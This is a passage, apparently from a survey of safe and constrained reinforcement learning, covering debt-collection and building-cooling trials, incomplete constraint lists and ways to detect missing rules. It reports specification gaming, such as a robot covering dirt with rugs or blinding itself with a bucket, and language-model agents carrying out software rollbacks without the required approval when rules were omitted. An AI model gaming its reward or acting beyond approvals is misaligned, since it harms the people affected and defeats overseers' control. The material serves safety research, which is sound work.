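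The owner of a failed shop whose only bank account holds next month's rent could meet all the conditions listed for segment 212, and that account makes a warrant attractive. The reward gives some protection to people who have nothing. In Government Technology's *New York State Pursues Delinquent Taxes With Analytics Tool*, an IBM manager said it can make more sense to pursue a business that owes $10,000 than one that owes $100,000, since some companies have no means to pay. The reward gives much less protection to someone who has a little money and needs it.

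None of the four published rules concerns hardship, though others among the 300 may. To write a hardship rule, staff would have to measure how much money a person needs to live on. The published examples of features cover what taxpayers owe, what they have paid and where they have money, but not living costs.

### Later work on debt collection

IBM offered the system to other agencies as the Tax Collections Optimizer. It is unclear what happened to the original, which New York called the Case Identification and Selection System. Slides by two department officials, Carzo and Dence (2019), describe a system of that name that uses business rules and predictive models to select tax returns for audit, but they don't cover collections. The state has published an inventory of its AI systems since September 2025, but Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that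 it omits several publicly known programs, so a missing entry would not show that a system had been retired.

Researchers have continued to treat debt collection as a constrained decision problem. In *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Wang schedules phone calls to debtors under a daily call limit. *JUBILEE* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that evaluate a new collection policy using data gathered under a different one, as Abe and colleagues had to do in 2010.

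Other researchers have limited the form of the policy. Chehrazi, Glynn and Weber (2019), in *Dynamic Credit-Collections Optimization*, found the best policy for a mathematical model of overdue credit-card accounts. The bank acts only on accounts that fall on one side of a boundary on a chart of account balance against repayment rate. Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning*, train a neural network to follow the same pattern. The network is penalized if its collection effort falls as the balance rises, or rises as repayment becomes more likely. This makes the policy easier for a person to check before using it. Mark and colleagues warn that a network without such guidance may make erratic decisions about minorities, for whom data are scarce.

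The pattern makes the policy more consistent, but it doesn't protect people in hardship. If two debtors have the same balance, the policy must put at least as much pressure on the one less likely to repay, even if the reason is a lost job.

More recent systems use language models to negotiate with debtors. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) aims for models that negotiate on their own and make decisions in real time, which earlier systems left to people. *Everyone is unique* (2026), which cites the New York work, also concerns negotiation by dialogue systems. A list of rules is harder to apply to these systems because they can say almost anything, whereas New York's program could check each of its eleven possible actions before acting. A ban on misleading debtors works only if a program or person can recognise a misleading sentence.

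## Case: cooling commercial buildings

New York's tax program could check its rules against facts already on file, but many limits in a cooling plant concern temperatures and flows that an action will produce some minutes later. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a learner under both kinds of limit at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

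Such a plant pumps cold water to the buildings, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air. The warmed water returns to chillers, which work like large refrigerators and move its heat into a second loop of water. That loop carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. Running the towers harder increases their power use but reduces the chillers'. A rule-based program, the *sequence of operations*, normally controls which machines run and at what settings.

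In the trials, the learner took over these decisions. Every five minutes it chose 12 values, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the number of towers in use and the flow through the second loop. Ordinary controllers then held the machines to those values. The learner's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervisory control, as opposed to letting a learner replace or retune the low-level controllers.

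### One decision every five minutes

Each decision had four steps:

1. The program generated combinations of the 12 settings and dropped those that broke a limit on actions. Without limits, even a coarse grid of values gives about 10 million combinations. With them, about 100,000 remained, and the program thinned out any larger set at random to about that number.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, along with the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings would reach.
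3. The program discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit on a reading. To be cautious, it first moved each prediction towards the limit by one standard deviation of the ten networks' estimates.
4. It usually took the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, it instead picked at random, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.

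Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks' average prediction is 44.2°F. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5, the adjusted value is 44.7 and the combination passes. If it is 1, the adjusted value is 45.2 and the program discards the combination. The first filter works like an action mask. The second depends on the networks, which learn from the same data and can all make the same mistake.

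In early versions of the networks, the predictions barely depended on the settings. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about the effect of changing them. A filter based on such a network is useless, because the network predicts nearly the same reading for every combination of settings and the filter therefore rejects all of them or none. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, since the networks could predict well from the plant's current state alone.

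Luo and colleagues therefore worked with cooling experts to write a few dozen checks, such as one on how energy use should change when the plant goes from two chillers to one. They also hand-picked the inputs for each group of predictions and trained only on data collected while the learner was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so deciding whether to stop one requires predicting whether the others can handle the load for that long. Because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, hand-written rules set the number of chillers running, and the learner chose the other settings.

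### Eighty-three limits

The constraint list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on future readings. Limits on actions had to hold every time. A simple one might cap a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F. The team accepted occasional violations of the limits on future readings, because weather and demand could push a reading past its limit whatever the learner did. The team considered penalizing each violation instead, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants.

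The list was also difficult to write. According to Luo and colleagues, a facility manager can easily tell whether a particular situation breaks a constraint, but listing all the constraints beforehand, in a mathematical form a program can use, is much harder. The managers had never had to think about limits in this way, and they and Trane wrote the list specifically for the learner.

The old controller did not need a list of constraints. Its rules specified what to do, which kept the plant out of many bad situations without anyone having to list them. A learner that searches 100,000 combinations can find actions that no engineer would have programmed, so someone has to forbid the harmful ones in advance.

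Some of the limits were also complicated in themselves. One of them had the form

t₁ ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂) ) ) )

where t₁ is a temperature and the other symbols are measurements or values set by the manager, which may change over time. The formula makes sense as a sliding target. As o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, the target falls from l₁ to h₁, and t₁ may exceed it by 3 degrees but may never exceed h₃. Suppose the target falls from 50 to 42 degrees as o₁ rises from 60 to 80. At o₁ = 70 the target is 46, so t₁ may be at most 49, provided h₃ is no lower. An experienced operator might describe this as "colder water on hotter days, within reason".

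### How errors in the list came to light

The program sometimes had no action left after filtering because some limits conflicted. For example, one limit might require a minimum water flow when two pumps run, while another caps the flow below that minimum at low load. Luo and colleagues traced such conflicts to particular limits and worked with Trane to decide which of those limits the plant needed.

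The team also regularly compared the learner's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the list had kept the learner from choosing an action that the old controller had taken, so the team relaxed the limit. In other cases, both controllers broke the same limit on a reading, which suggested that the limit was tighter than normal operation required.

All these signs reveal limits that are too strict. A missing limit leaves the learner with more actions, so the program is less likely to run out of allowed ones. A comparison with the old controller would show the learner behaving unusually, but so would most real savings. In the trials, the learner often made the water from the towers colder than the old controller did, which reduced the plant's total power use. If the colder water had slowly damaged a pump, the same log entries would still have looked like a success.

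One of the reported successes shows how a limit can fail to cover what people care about. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learner found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as correcting for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the pipe's sensor was wrong, the building was getting 47°F water with no violation recorded. The list of constraints needed another item, such as a maximum difference between the two sensors' readings or a check against a third thermometer.

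The team could have noticed a missing limit only through evidence from outside the list, such as a tenant's complaint, an inspection of the machines, or an engineer's objection to an unusual action. The revisions that Luo and colleagues describe all loosened limits or reconciled them.

### Handing control back

The old controller ran the plant by default. The learner could send recommendations, but the plant did not use them until an operator flipped a switch. Even then, the building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the machines.

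The old controller took over automatically if the learner broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Trane and the DeepMind and Google team could also switch the learner off whenever its recommendations worried them. After a manual shutdown, the learner stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

These layers differ in how well they protect against a danger that nobody has listed. The automatic triggers offer little protection because they mostly respond to listed dangers. The building's own checks may catch an unlisted one, since they don't depend on the learner's list, and a worried operator may too. Handing back control also works better here than with the walking robot described earlier, whose weak backup made falls more common. A cooling plant changes slowly, and its old controller can already run it, though it can't undo wear on a chiller.

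### Savings of 9 and 13 per cent

The test at each site lasted three months. The learner and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days, so the weather and the mix of weekdays and weekends were similar for both. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

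The learner used about 9 per cent less energy than the old controllers at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned the old controllers before the tests, so the savings over an average plant would probably be larger. But the learner saved most in cool weather and at low demand. When it is hot, the machines run near full capacity, so there is little to optimise. One of the tests ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, and a test in only the hottest months might have shown a smaller saving.

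Luo and colleagues report that in one experiment the learner met the limits on readings most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller's. Tenants were already living with the old controller, so this result is reassuring about comfort. It is weaker evidence about the filter, because some violations came from limits too tight for either controller to meet.

The savings grew during the tests, and the team offers three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and cooler weather. Separating them would have required *ablations*, tests that remove one component at a time. The team ran none because weather, demand and equipment kept changing, and each version would have needed a long run alongside the full system. The trials therefore can't show how much any of the 83 limits increased energy use, or whether the uncertainty margin prevented any violations.

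### A data centre in China

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre during 2024, for more than 2,000 hours in total. The policy set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each cooling unit. It learned only from existing records, without experimenting on the live system.

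The main limits were a maximum temperature of 25°C in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, and a cap on the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit. Zhan and colleagues put both in the reward. For each sensor in a cold aisle, the learner pays a penalty proportional to

ln( 1 + exp(T − ρ) )

where T is the temperature and ρ the limit. The formula gives 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The learner therefore has a reason to keep some distance from the limit but, as with traffic rules written into the reward, it can trade a violation for a gain elsewhere.

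No violations occurred in the data centre. The training method also kept the learner close to recorded actions, which came from cautious conventional controllers. The operator limited the risk further by letting the learner control only four of a room's cooling units at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. On a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, two other learning methods used little energy but let the cold aisle get too warm, while the team's method stayed within the limit.

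The reported saving is 14 to 21 per cent. The 20 and 21 per cent figures compare autumn runs of 55 and 24 hours, in which the learner controlled all units, with a few hours of conventional control in May. A two-week run with four units in June, followed by two weeks of conventional control, is better evidence, and the learner used less energy at every level of server load.

These figures cover only the cooling units in the room. The learner tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which shifts some of the work to the chillers elsewhere in the building. Zhan and colleagues expect the chillers' extra energy use to be marginal, but their efficiency measure does not include it.

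### A house in Indiana

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which complaints revealed a gap in the limits on a learner. For a month in early 2025, the learner adjusted the thermostat of an occupied house from the 1920s. The occupants had asked for 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C at other times. The reward penalised departures from these temperatures, and a hard limit prevented thermostat settings below 17°C.

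The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times. The first complaint came on the second day, when the learner had let the house get cold. When they made the other two, the thermostat setting and the measured temperature were both exactly the 18°C they had asked for, and no limit had failed. Comfort also depends on factors such as clothing and activity, which the system did not measure. It measured the temperature in the duct that carries air back from the rooms, not where people were sitting.

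The learner cut heating energy by 20.9 per cent compared with ordinary operation two winters earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.4 per cent. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for the lower indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0 per cent. A conventional planning controller they had tested in the same house saved 11.3 per cent after the same adjustment, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

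Mulayim and colleagues also encountered failed connections to the thermostat, which temperature limits would not guard against. When the connection fails, the program may record an action that never happened, and the policy then learns the wrong effects for that action. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data. Failures of the connection or the measuring system interrupted their test five times, and they lost about a week.

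### How much evidence there is

| Trial | What the learner set | Limits | Duration | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, two cooling plants | 12 plant settings | 59 on actions, 24 on predicted readings | 3 months per site, alternate days | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues, two server rooms | Fan speeds and valves | Two kinds of temperature limit, as penalties | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21%, cooling units only |
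| Mulayim and colleagues, one house | Thermostat | No setting below 17°C, comfort in the reward | 1 month | 20.9%, or 8.0% at equal indoor temperature |

The trials used different baselines, so their savings are not directly comparable. Mulayim and colleagues also list a 30-day test from 2025 in a residential unit of a Swiss demonstration building, where a learner controlled the heating valves and saved 26 to 32 per cent. The four earlier home tests they found, including the Swiss one, lasted only 43 days in total.

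Savings are probably overestimated in many trials that control only part of a larger building. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) point out that if a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. In their simulated example, a controller that ran a quarter of a building appeared to cut that part's heating bill by $1.83, or 18 per cent. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the true saving was $0.62, or 1.5 per cent of the whole bill.

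Of the 80 papers reviewed on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected for the error. The trials by Luo and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they measured the central plant's energy use.

Production use of reinforcement learning in data centres is still at an early stage, according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Some developers plan to start even more cautiously than the Chinese operator did. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the learner computes actions from live data, but the program only logs them for comparison with the existing controller. A shadow test could reveal limits that are too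 strict before the learner controls anything, but it can't show what the learner's unusual actions would do to the equipment.

Reinforcement learning has been tested less on electricity grids than in buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds that tests on real systems are rare and mostly confined to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings, while research on the grid itself relies mainly on simulation. Most of a grid's limits, such as those on voltage and on the load each line carries, must hold at every moment. The review warns that a method that satisfies these limits in theory may still break them in practice, because simulations differ from the real grid.

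### Does Google's data-centre cooling count?

In 2016, Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut its cooling energy by 40 per cent. This is the best-known example of machine learning in cooling, but it is also one of the least documented. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised the claim because it had not been peer-reviewed and others could not reproduce it.

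Rawat counts the trials by Luo and colleagues as reinforcement learning in the field, but as two experiments rather than a lasting rollout. He leaves out Google's data centres until a public first-hand source shows that they used reinforcement learning rather than *predictive control*, which uses a model to plan ahead. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centres, which supports counting the later Google system, but their source is a 2018 company blog post.

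Reinforcement learning and predictive control also overlap, as Mulayim and colleagues observe. The controller in the 2022 trials predicts the next 15 minutes and searches for the best settings, much as predictive control does. It counts as a reinforcement learner because it tries actions whose results are uncertain and retrains on those results every day. Trying such actions is also the main reason it needs a constraint list more than the old controller did.

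## Checking for dangers the list leaves out

Designers can protect a learning helicopter with a single override, a fixed program that takes over from the policy and makes the helicopter climb if it gets too close to the ground. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, say that such overrides work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt that anyone could write an override for every failure of a learner that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Even for cooling plants with 12 settings, the plants' managers found the limits hard to list.

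Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about rewards. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but that penalty wouldn't cover short-circuiting a socket or damaging a wall. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot may cause a lot of damage to the rest of the room to gain a tiny advantage.

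### When a partial list makes things worse

Suppose a learner can choose among three routes, and its designers have listed only one of the two kinds of damage it might do.

| Route | Reward | Damage | Is the damage on the list? | Reward minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | Yes | −10 |
| B | 9 | 50 | No | −41 |
| C | 7 | 0 | No damage | 7 |

With no list, the learner takes route A. If the designers forbid the listed damage, it takes route B, since 9 is more than 7. It obeys the rule, but the result is 31 points worse than with no list. The learner takes route C only if the list includes both kinds of damage.

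A partial list doesn't always make things worse. If route B had earned 6 instead of 9, forbidding the damage on route A would have sent the learner to C. But a new rule always diverts the learner to the most rewarding option left, which may be more harmful than the one the rule removed. Designers therefore need to check what the learner does instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more general version of the problem. In their model, people care about several features of the world that compete for the same resources, and a robot's reward counts only some of them. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every uncounted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower that feature further and use the freed resources to raise a counted one.

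Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If no score can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each. A program that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. In their calculation, the total rises before it falls, so an early test could make the program look beneficial.

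They also show that the loss has no limit if the uncounted features can fall far enough and gains in the counted ones can't make up for it. Capping the listed harms doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can still sacrifice unlisted features for reward. However, the model assumes that the robot optimises its reward completely and that all the features compete. Features don't always compete; for example, a robot has nothing to gain from breaking a vase on the far side of the room.

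Better optimisation can increase the danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that pursues a faulty fixed objective very competently causes a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples of programs exploiting loopholes their designers left, including some that used a bug in a physics simulator to "surf" on boxes.

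Training on an incomplete objective can also make a system less safe. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested models on tasks with restricted permissions. The original model completed the task safely in 72.9 per cent of attempts. The rate was 25.0 per cent after training on the task alone and 91.7 per cent after training that also penalised violations.

*RLVP* (2026) reports similar results for rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds. An agent can settle a billing dispute just as well by phoning the customer outside business hours, so a reward for settling disputes gives it no reason to respect those hours. Adding a penalty brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. In both experiments, the researchers measured the kinds of violation they penalised. The results therefore support adding a known rule, but they don't show what happens to harms nobody listed.

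### What a return policy misses

A return policy doesn't need a list of traps, so it depends less on foresight than a constraint list does. But it still needs a home state, known or learned dynamics, and a state description that includes everything that matters.

Moldovan and Abbeel's safety condition depends only on whether the robot would reach home, so harm along the way doesn't count. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians but splashes them because it doesn't slow down for puddles. The car would still have a perfect safety level if it always got back to its garage. The paper also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house, which wouldn't have stopped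 it from returning to its charger.

A robot can also appear to have restored everything when it hasn't. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git's documented way of undoing a saved version did not fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. A check that compared only the files' contents could miss the difference.

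A return policy can also be a poor one, such as when a robot can get out of a ditch only by draining its battery and grinding down its wheels. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* therefore proposes counting an action as reversible only if the agent can undo it within a set budget.

Designers could extend the home state to include the carpet, the vase and the pedestrians' clothes, but they would then be writing another list, of things to restore. They would also have to leave some things off this list, because a robot that must put everything back can't deliver a box.

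### Why experience can't complete the list

A learner can't discover every danger missing from the list by trial and error if one of the trials may be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

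Suppose the learner goes left with probability p. If Hell is on the left, it ends up there with probability p, and if Hell is on the right, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no choice of p does well in both possible worlds. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no evidence about which side Hell is on.

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier research by the assumption it makes to avoid this problem. Most methods assume the learner can recover from every error, for example because someone resets it regularly. Others give it prior knowledge, such as a constraint list or a policy known to be safe. A smaller group, which includes their own method, lets the learner ask a mentor for help.

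Some researchers avoid the problem by judging a learner only on how well it does from its current position. By that standard, a learner in Hell succeeds, because every action there is equally bad.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient standard leads to trouble. They call a learner *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it is. They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, they prove that any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the learner. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner ends up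 either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

The proof first shows that such a learner must try everything again and again. Suppose it jumps off a ledge three times and then never jumps again. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen but gives it the maximum reward forever after a fourth jump. The learner would never find this out, so it would not be optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out stopping after any number of jumps, as long as the learner keeps coming back to the ledge.

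If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7 per cent, and that chance approaches zero as the jumps continue. The learner can survive only if it eventually has no more opportunities to make such jumps. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for learners whose reward only has to approach the best possible on average over time.

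The theorem doesn't predict when destruction will happen. "Incapacitated" is also a broad term. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but a person or an autopilot unable to destroy themselves would have lost many ordinary abilities.

The theorem also doesn't cover learners that give up on being optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step from a familiar action. Another action might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or might never give any. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will ever give one is 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another failed attempt would reduce the learner's value by 0.05, while the expected benefit is less than 0.005. A learner that compares the two stops trying the action, which Cohen and colleagues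 consider reasonable.

Learners with return policies or hard constraints also refuse some actions permanently, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will fail. But the theorem doesn't identify which actions to refuse. Learners need prior knowledge or outside help to determine that, and the knowledge may be incomplete.

### Keeping the true score hidden

To measure the effect of a missing rule, researchers need to know the rule and keep it from the learner. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small test worlds on this principle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In each world, the learner receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers actually want.

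In one world, a box blocks the shortest path to the goal. The learner can push the box down, where it can't be pushed back, or take a longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if in a corner. A return policy would detect the problem only if the home state included the box's position.

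In another environment, the learner earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, every plant looks watered to it. Neither a limit on dry plants nor a return policy would help if it relied on the same blocked view.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to detect what the reward left out. They described listing every safety constraint by hand as laborious and brittle. In another test world, they did supply a constraint, based on the robot's distance from water, and tested whether the learner could satisfy it throughout training.

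Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used a hidden score to test whether penalties could correct a cleaning robot's behaviour. The robot earned reward when a sensor detected fewer dirty squares, but the hidden score counted only dirt delivered to a bin. The robot learned to cover dirt with rugs and delivered none. Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending a run with undelivered dirt. After retraining, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, but it still picked up a third and never delivered it.

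In this world, the sensor's total always equals the true score plus the number of penalised acts, because dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must have been delivered, covered or carried off. A hard limit on those acts would guarantee a minimum true score for any sensor total. This guarantee holds only if the list includes every way to raise the sensor's total without delivering dirt. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the total could rise with no delivery and no penalty.

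### Removing a rule on purpose

Designers can use the same idea to find out how well their checks detect missing rules:

1. Remove one known rule from the list, in a simulator or another setting where breaking it does no harm.
2. Keep a program running that records violations of that rule, and hide its results from the learner and from the people doing the checking.
3. Train the learner without the rule.
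4. Ask the checkers to look for problems in the usual way, using the logs, alarms and inspections they would have in service.
5. Compare what they find with the hidden record, then repeat the test with other rules.

If the learner breaks the rule and nobody notices, the checks would probably also miss a similar danger that nobody had listed. If the learner never breaks the rule, the rule may be redundant, or the learner may not have had a chance to break it.

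In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how missing rules affected five language-model agents. The agents worked on simulated office and computing tasks, each of which had a permitted way to finish. In some runs, the researchers replaced the agent's history with a summary that described its progress but left out what it was forbidden to do. They also varied whether the agent had a tool that would let it break the rules.

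| Rules in the agent's history | Tool for breaking them | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Absent | 0% |
| Kept | Available | 9.3% |
| Left out | Absent | 0% |
| Left out | Available | 55% |

Each row covers 300 runs. A missing rule went undetected until the agent had the means to break it. A system missing an important rule could pass every test and then fail after a software update added a new tool.

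Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task in which the agents had such a tool and were under pressure to finish. Without the rules, the agents committed violations in 62 per cent of 250 runs, with rates from 30 to 92 per cent depending on the model. They committed none when the rules were restored. In one task, an agent was allowed to prepare to roll software back to an earlier version but needed approval to carry out the rollback. When the summary omitted this requirement, the agents went ahead without approval in all 25 runs.

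In four of these tasks, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rules and 87 per cent when it left them out. But the 87 per cent isn't independent confirmation of the 62 per cent, because it comes from some of the same runs, on four tasks with especially high rates. These experiments concern instructions that an agent reads, not limits in a training algorithm. A language model's background knowledge may lead it to guess that it needs approval, but a cooling controller has no such knowledge. Because the scoring program had the complete rules, the study shows how much harm an omission can do, not how likely people are to notice it.

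Rule-removal tests also have to account for learners that do very little. *MANIGUARD* (2026) gives robots the same task with the safety rule left out, stated in words, or written as a formula. In one task, a jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed. A robot that never touches the jar can't break this rule, so the benchmark also compares violations only in runs where the robot starts handling the objects. One policy started handling them in only about a third of runs.

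*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses a hidden rule to evaluate a program that tries to infer that rule from expert behaviour. Across five simulated tasks, the inferred rules reduced violations by 34.6 to 96.8 per cent compared with an earlier method, a range wide enough to justify testing on several rules.

Suppose a designer removes 12 rules from the list and the checkers detect all 12 omissions. With 95 per cent confidence, their miss rate for such rules is below about 22 per cent. Their miss rate for unknown dangers is probably higher, because somebody had already thought of these 12.

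### Looking where the policy presses against a limit

Limits that the policy often reaches deserve particular attention, because it could earn more reward by exceeding them, and training is likely to push it towards ways around them. In methods that weight a safety penalty by a multiplier, a high multiplier points to such a limit. For hard limits, a designer can count how often the policy chooses an action at the edge of the allowed range, or how often the program blocks an action.

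The designer can then tighten one of these limits slightly, retrain the learner in simulation and compare all the recorded measurements, including those without a limit. In the three-route example, this comparison would show the learner moving from A to B, and also the damage on B if anyone measured it. At the cooling plant whose two sensors disagreed, the water stayed exactly at its limit, which was a good reason to check both sensors.

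A limit on average violations can hide a cluster of them, so designers should count violations and near misses separately for each kind of situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a policy that never breaks a rule in easy scenarios but often does in a hard one. If a policy has a violation rate of 50 per cent in one of ten equally common scenarios and no violations in the other nine, its average rate is only 5 per cent. A cluster of violations may mean that the hard situation needs its own rule.

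*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests further tests for learners that plan with a predictive model. One is to remove or alter parts of the model's description of the state and see which changes affect the decision. If removing a pedestrian doesn't change a car's route, either the pedestrian was irrelevant or the planner ignores pedestrians. Another is to check whether the planner tends to choose actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. If so, the reason may be that the model leaves out some of their bad effects.

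### Hazard analysis and incident logs

These tests cover only what someone has thought to measure. A team can use hazard analysis to look for other dangers before the system runs. In a hazard and operability study, long used in chemical plants, the team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if there were too much of something, too little, or none, or if it came too late. For the self-driving car, the team would ask what happens if it drives through a puddle too fast, and would find that it could splash a pedestrian, provided that someone thinks about people on the pavement as well as the car and its passengers.

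Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the system can observe them. They note that side effects are easier to identify when they stop the system from finishing its task. Reviewers should therefore examine successful runs as well as failed ones. They also need information from outside the system, because a robot may not sense the harm, or may detect a scratch on the wall without any indication that it is undesirable.

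Some dangers become apparent only when conditions change. The risk that a robot vacuum cleaner would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. In South Korea, one caught a sleeping woman's hair. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public repository where researchers can report such cases, so that designers can learn from each other's accidents. An operator's log should include complaints and near misses, along with what the system was doing and which limits were in force.

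An accident can have causes other than a missing rule. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends tracing a failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong, such as the sensors, the predictions, the objective or the execution of the plan. For example, a robot that hits a glass door needs a new rule if none covers doors, but another rule won't help if one already exists and the camera can't see glass.

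Increasing the penalty for a known violation can fail for the same reason. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and a harmful one that earns 1. The learner's model has no data on the harm, so it predicts a cost of zero for both actions, and the learner chooses the harmful one. Each real violation raises the multiplier on predicted cost, but the product is still zero, so the learner keeps making the same choice until someone corrects the model.

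## Adding missing dangers with human help

People can often recognise a danger that they never thought to write down, as the managers of the cooling plants could. Researchers have tried four ways of using this ability. A person can block dangerous actions as the learner proposes them, judge hypothetical situations that the learner generates, demonstrate the task, or answer questions when the learner is in an unfamiliar state.

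### Blocking actions before they happen

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learner play an Atari video game and could block any action before it reached the game. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the learner received a penalty. After about four hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

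| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
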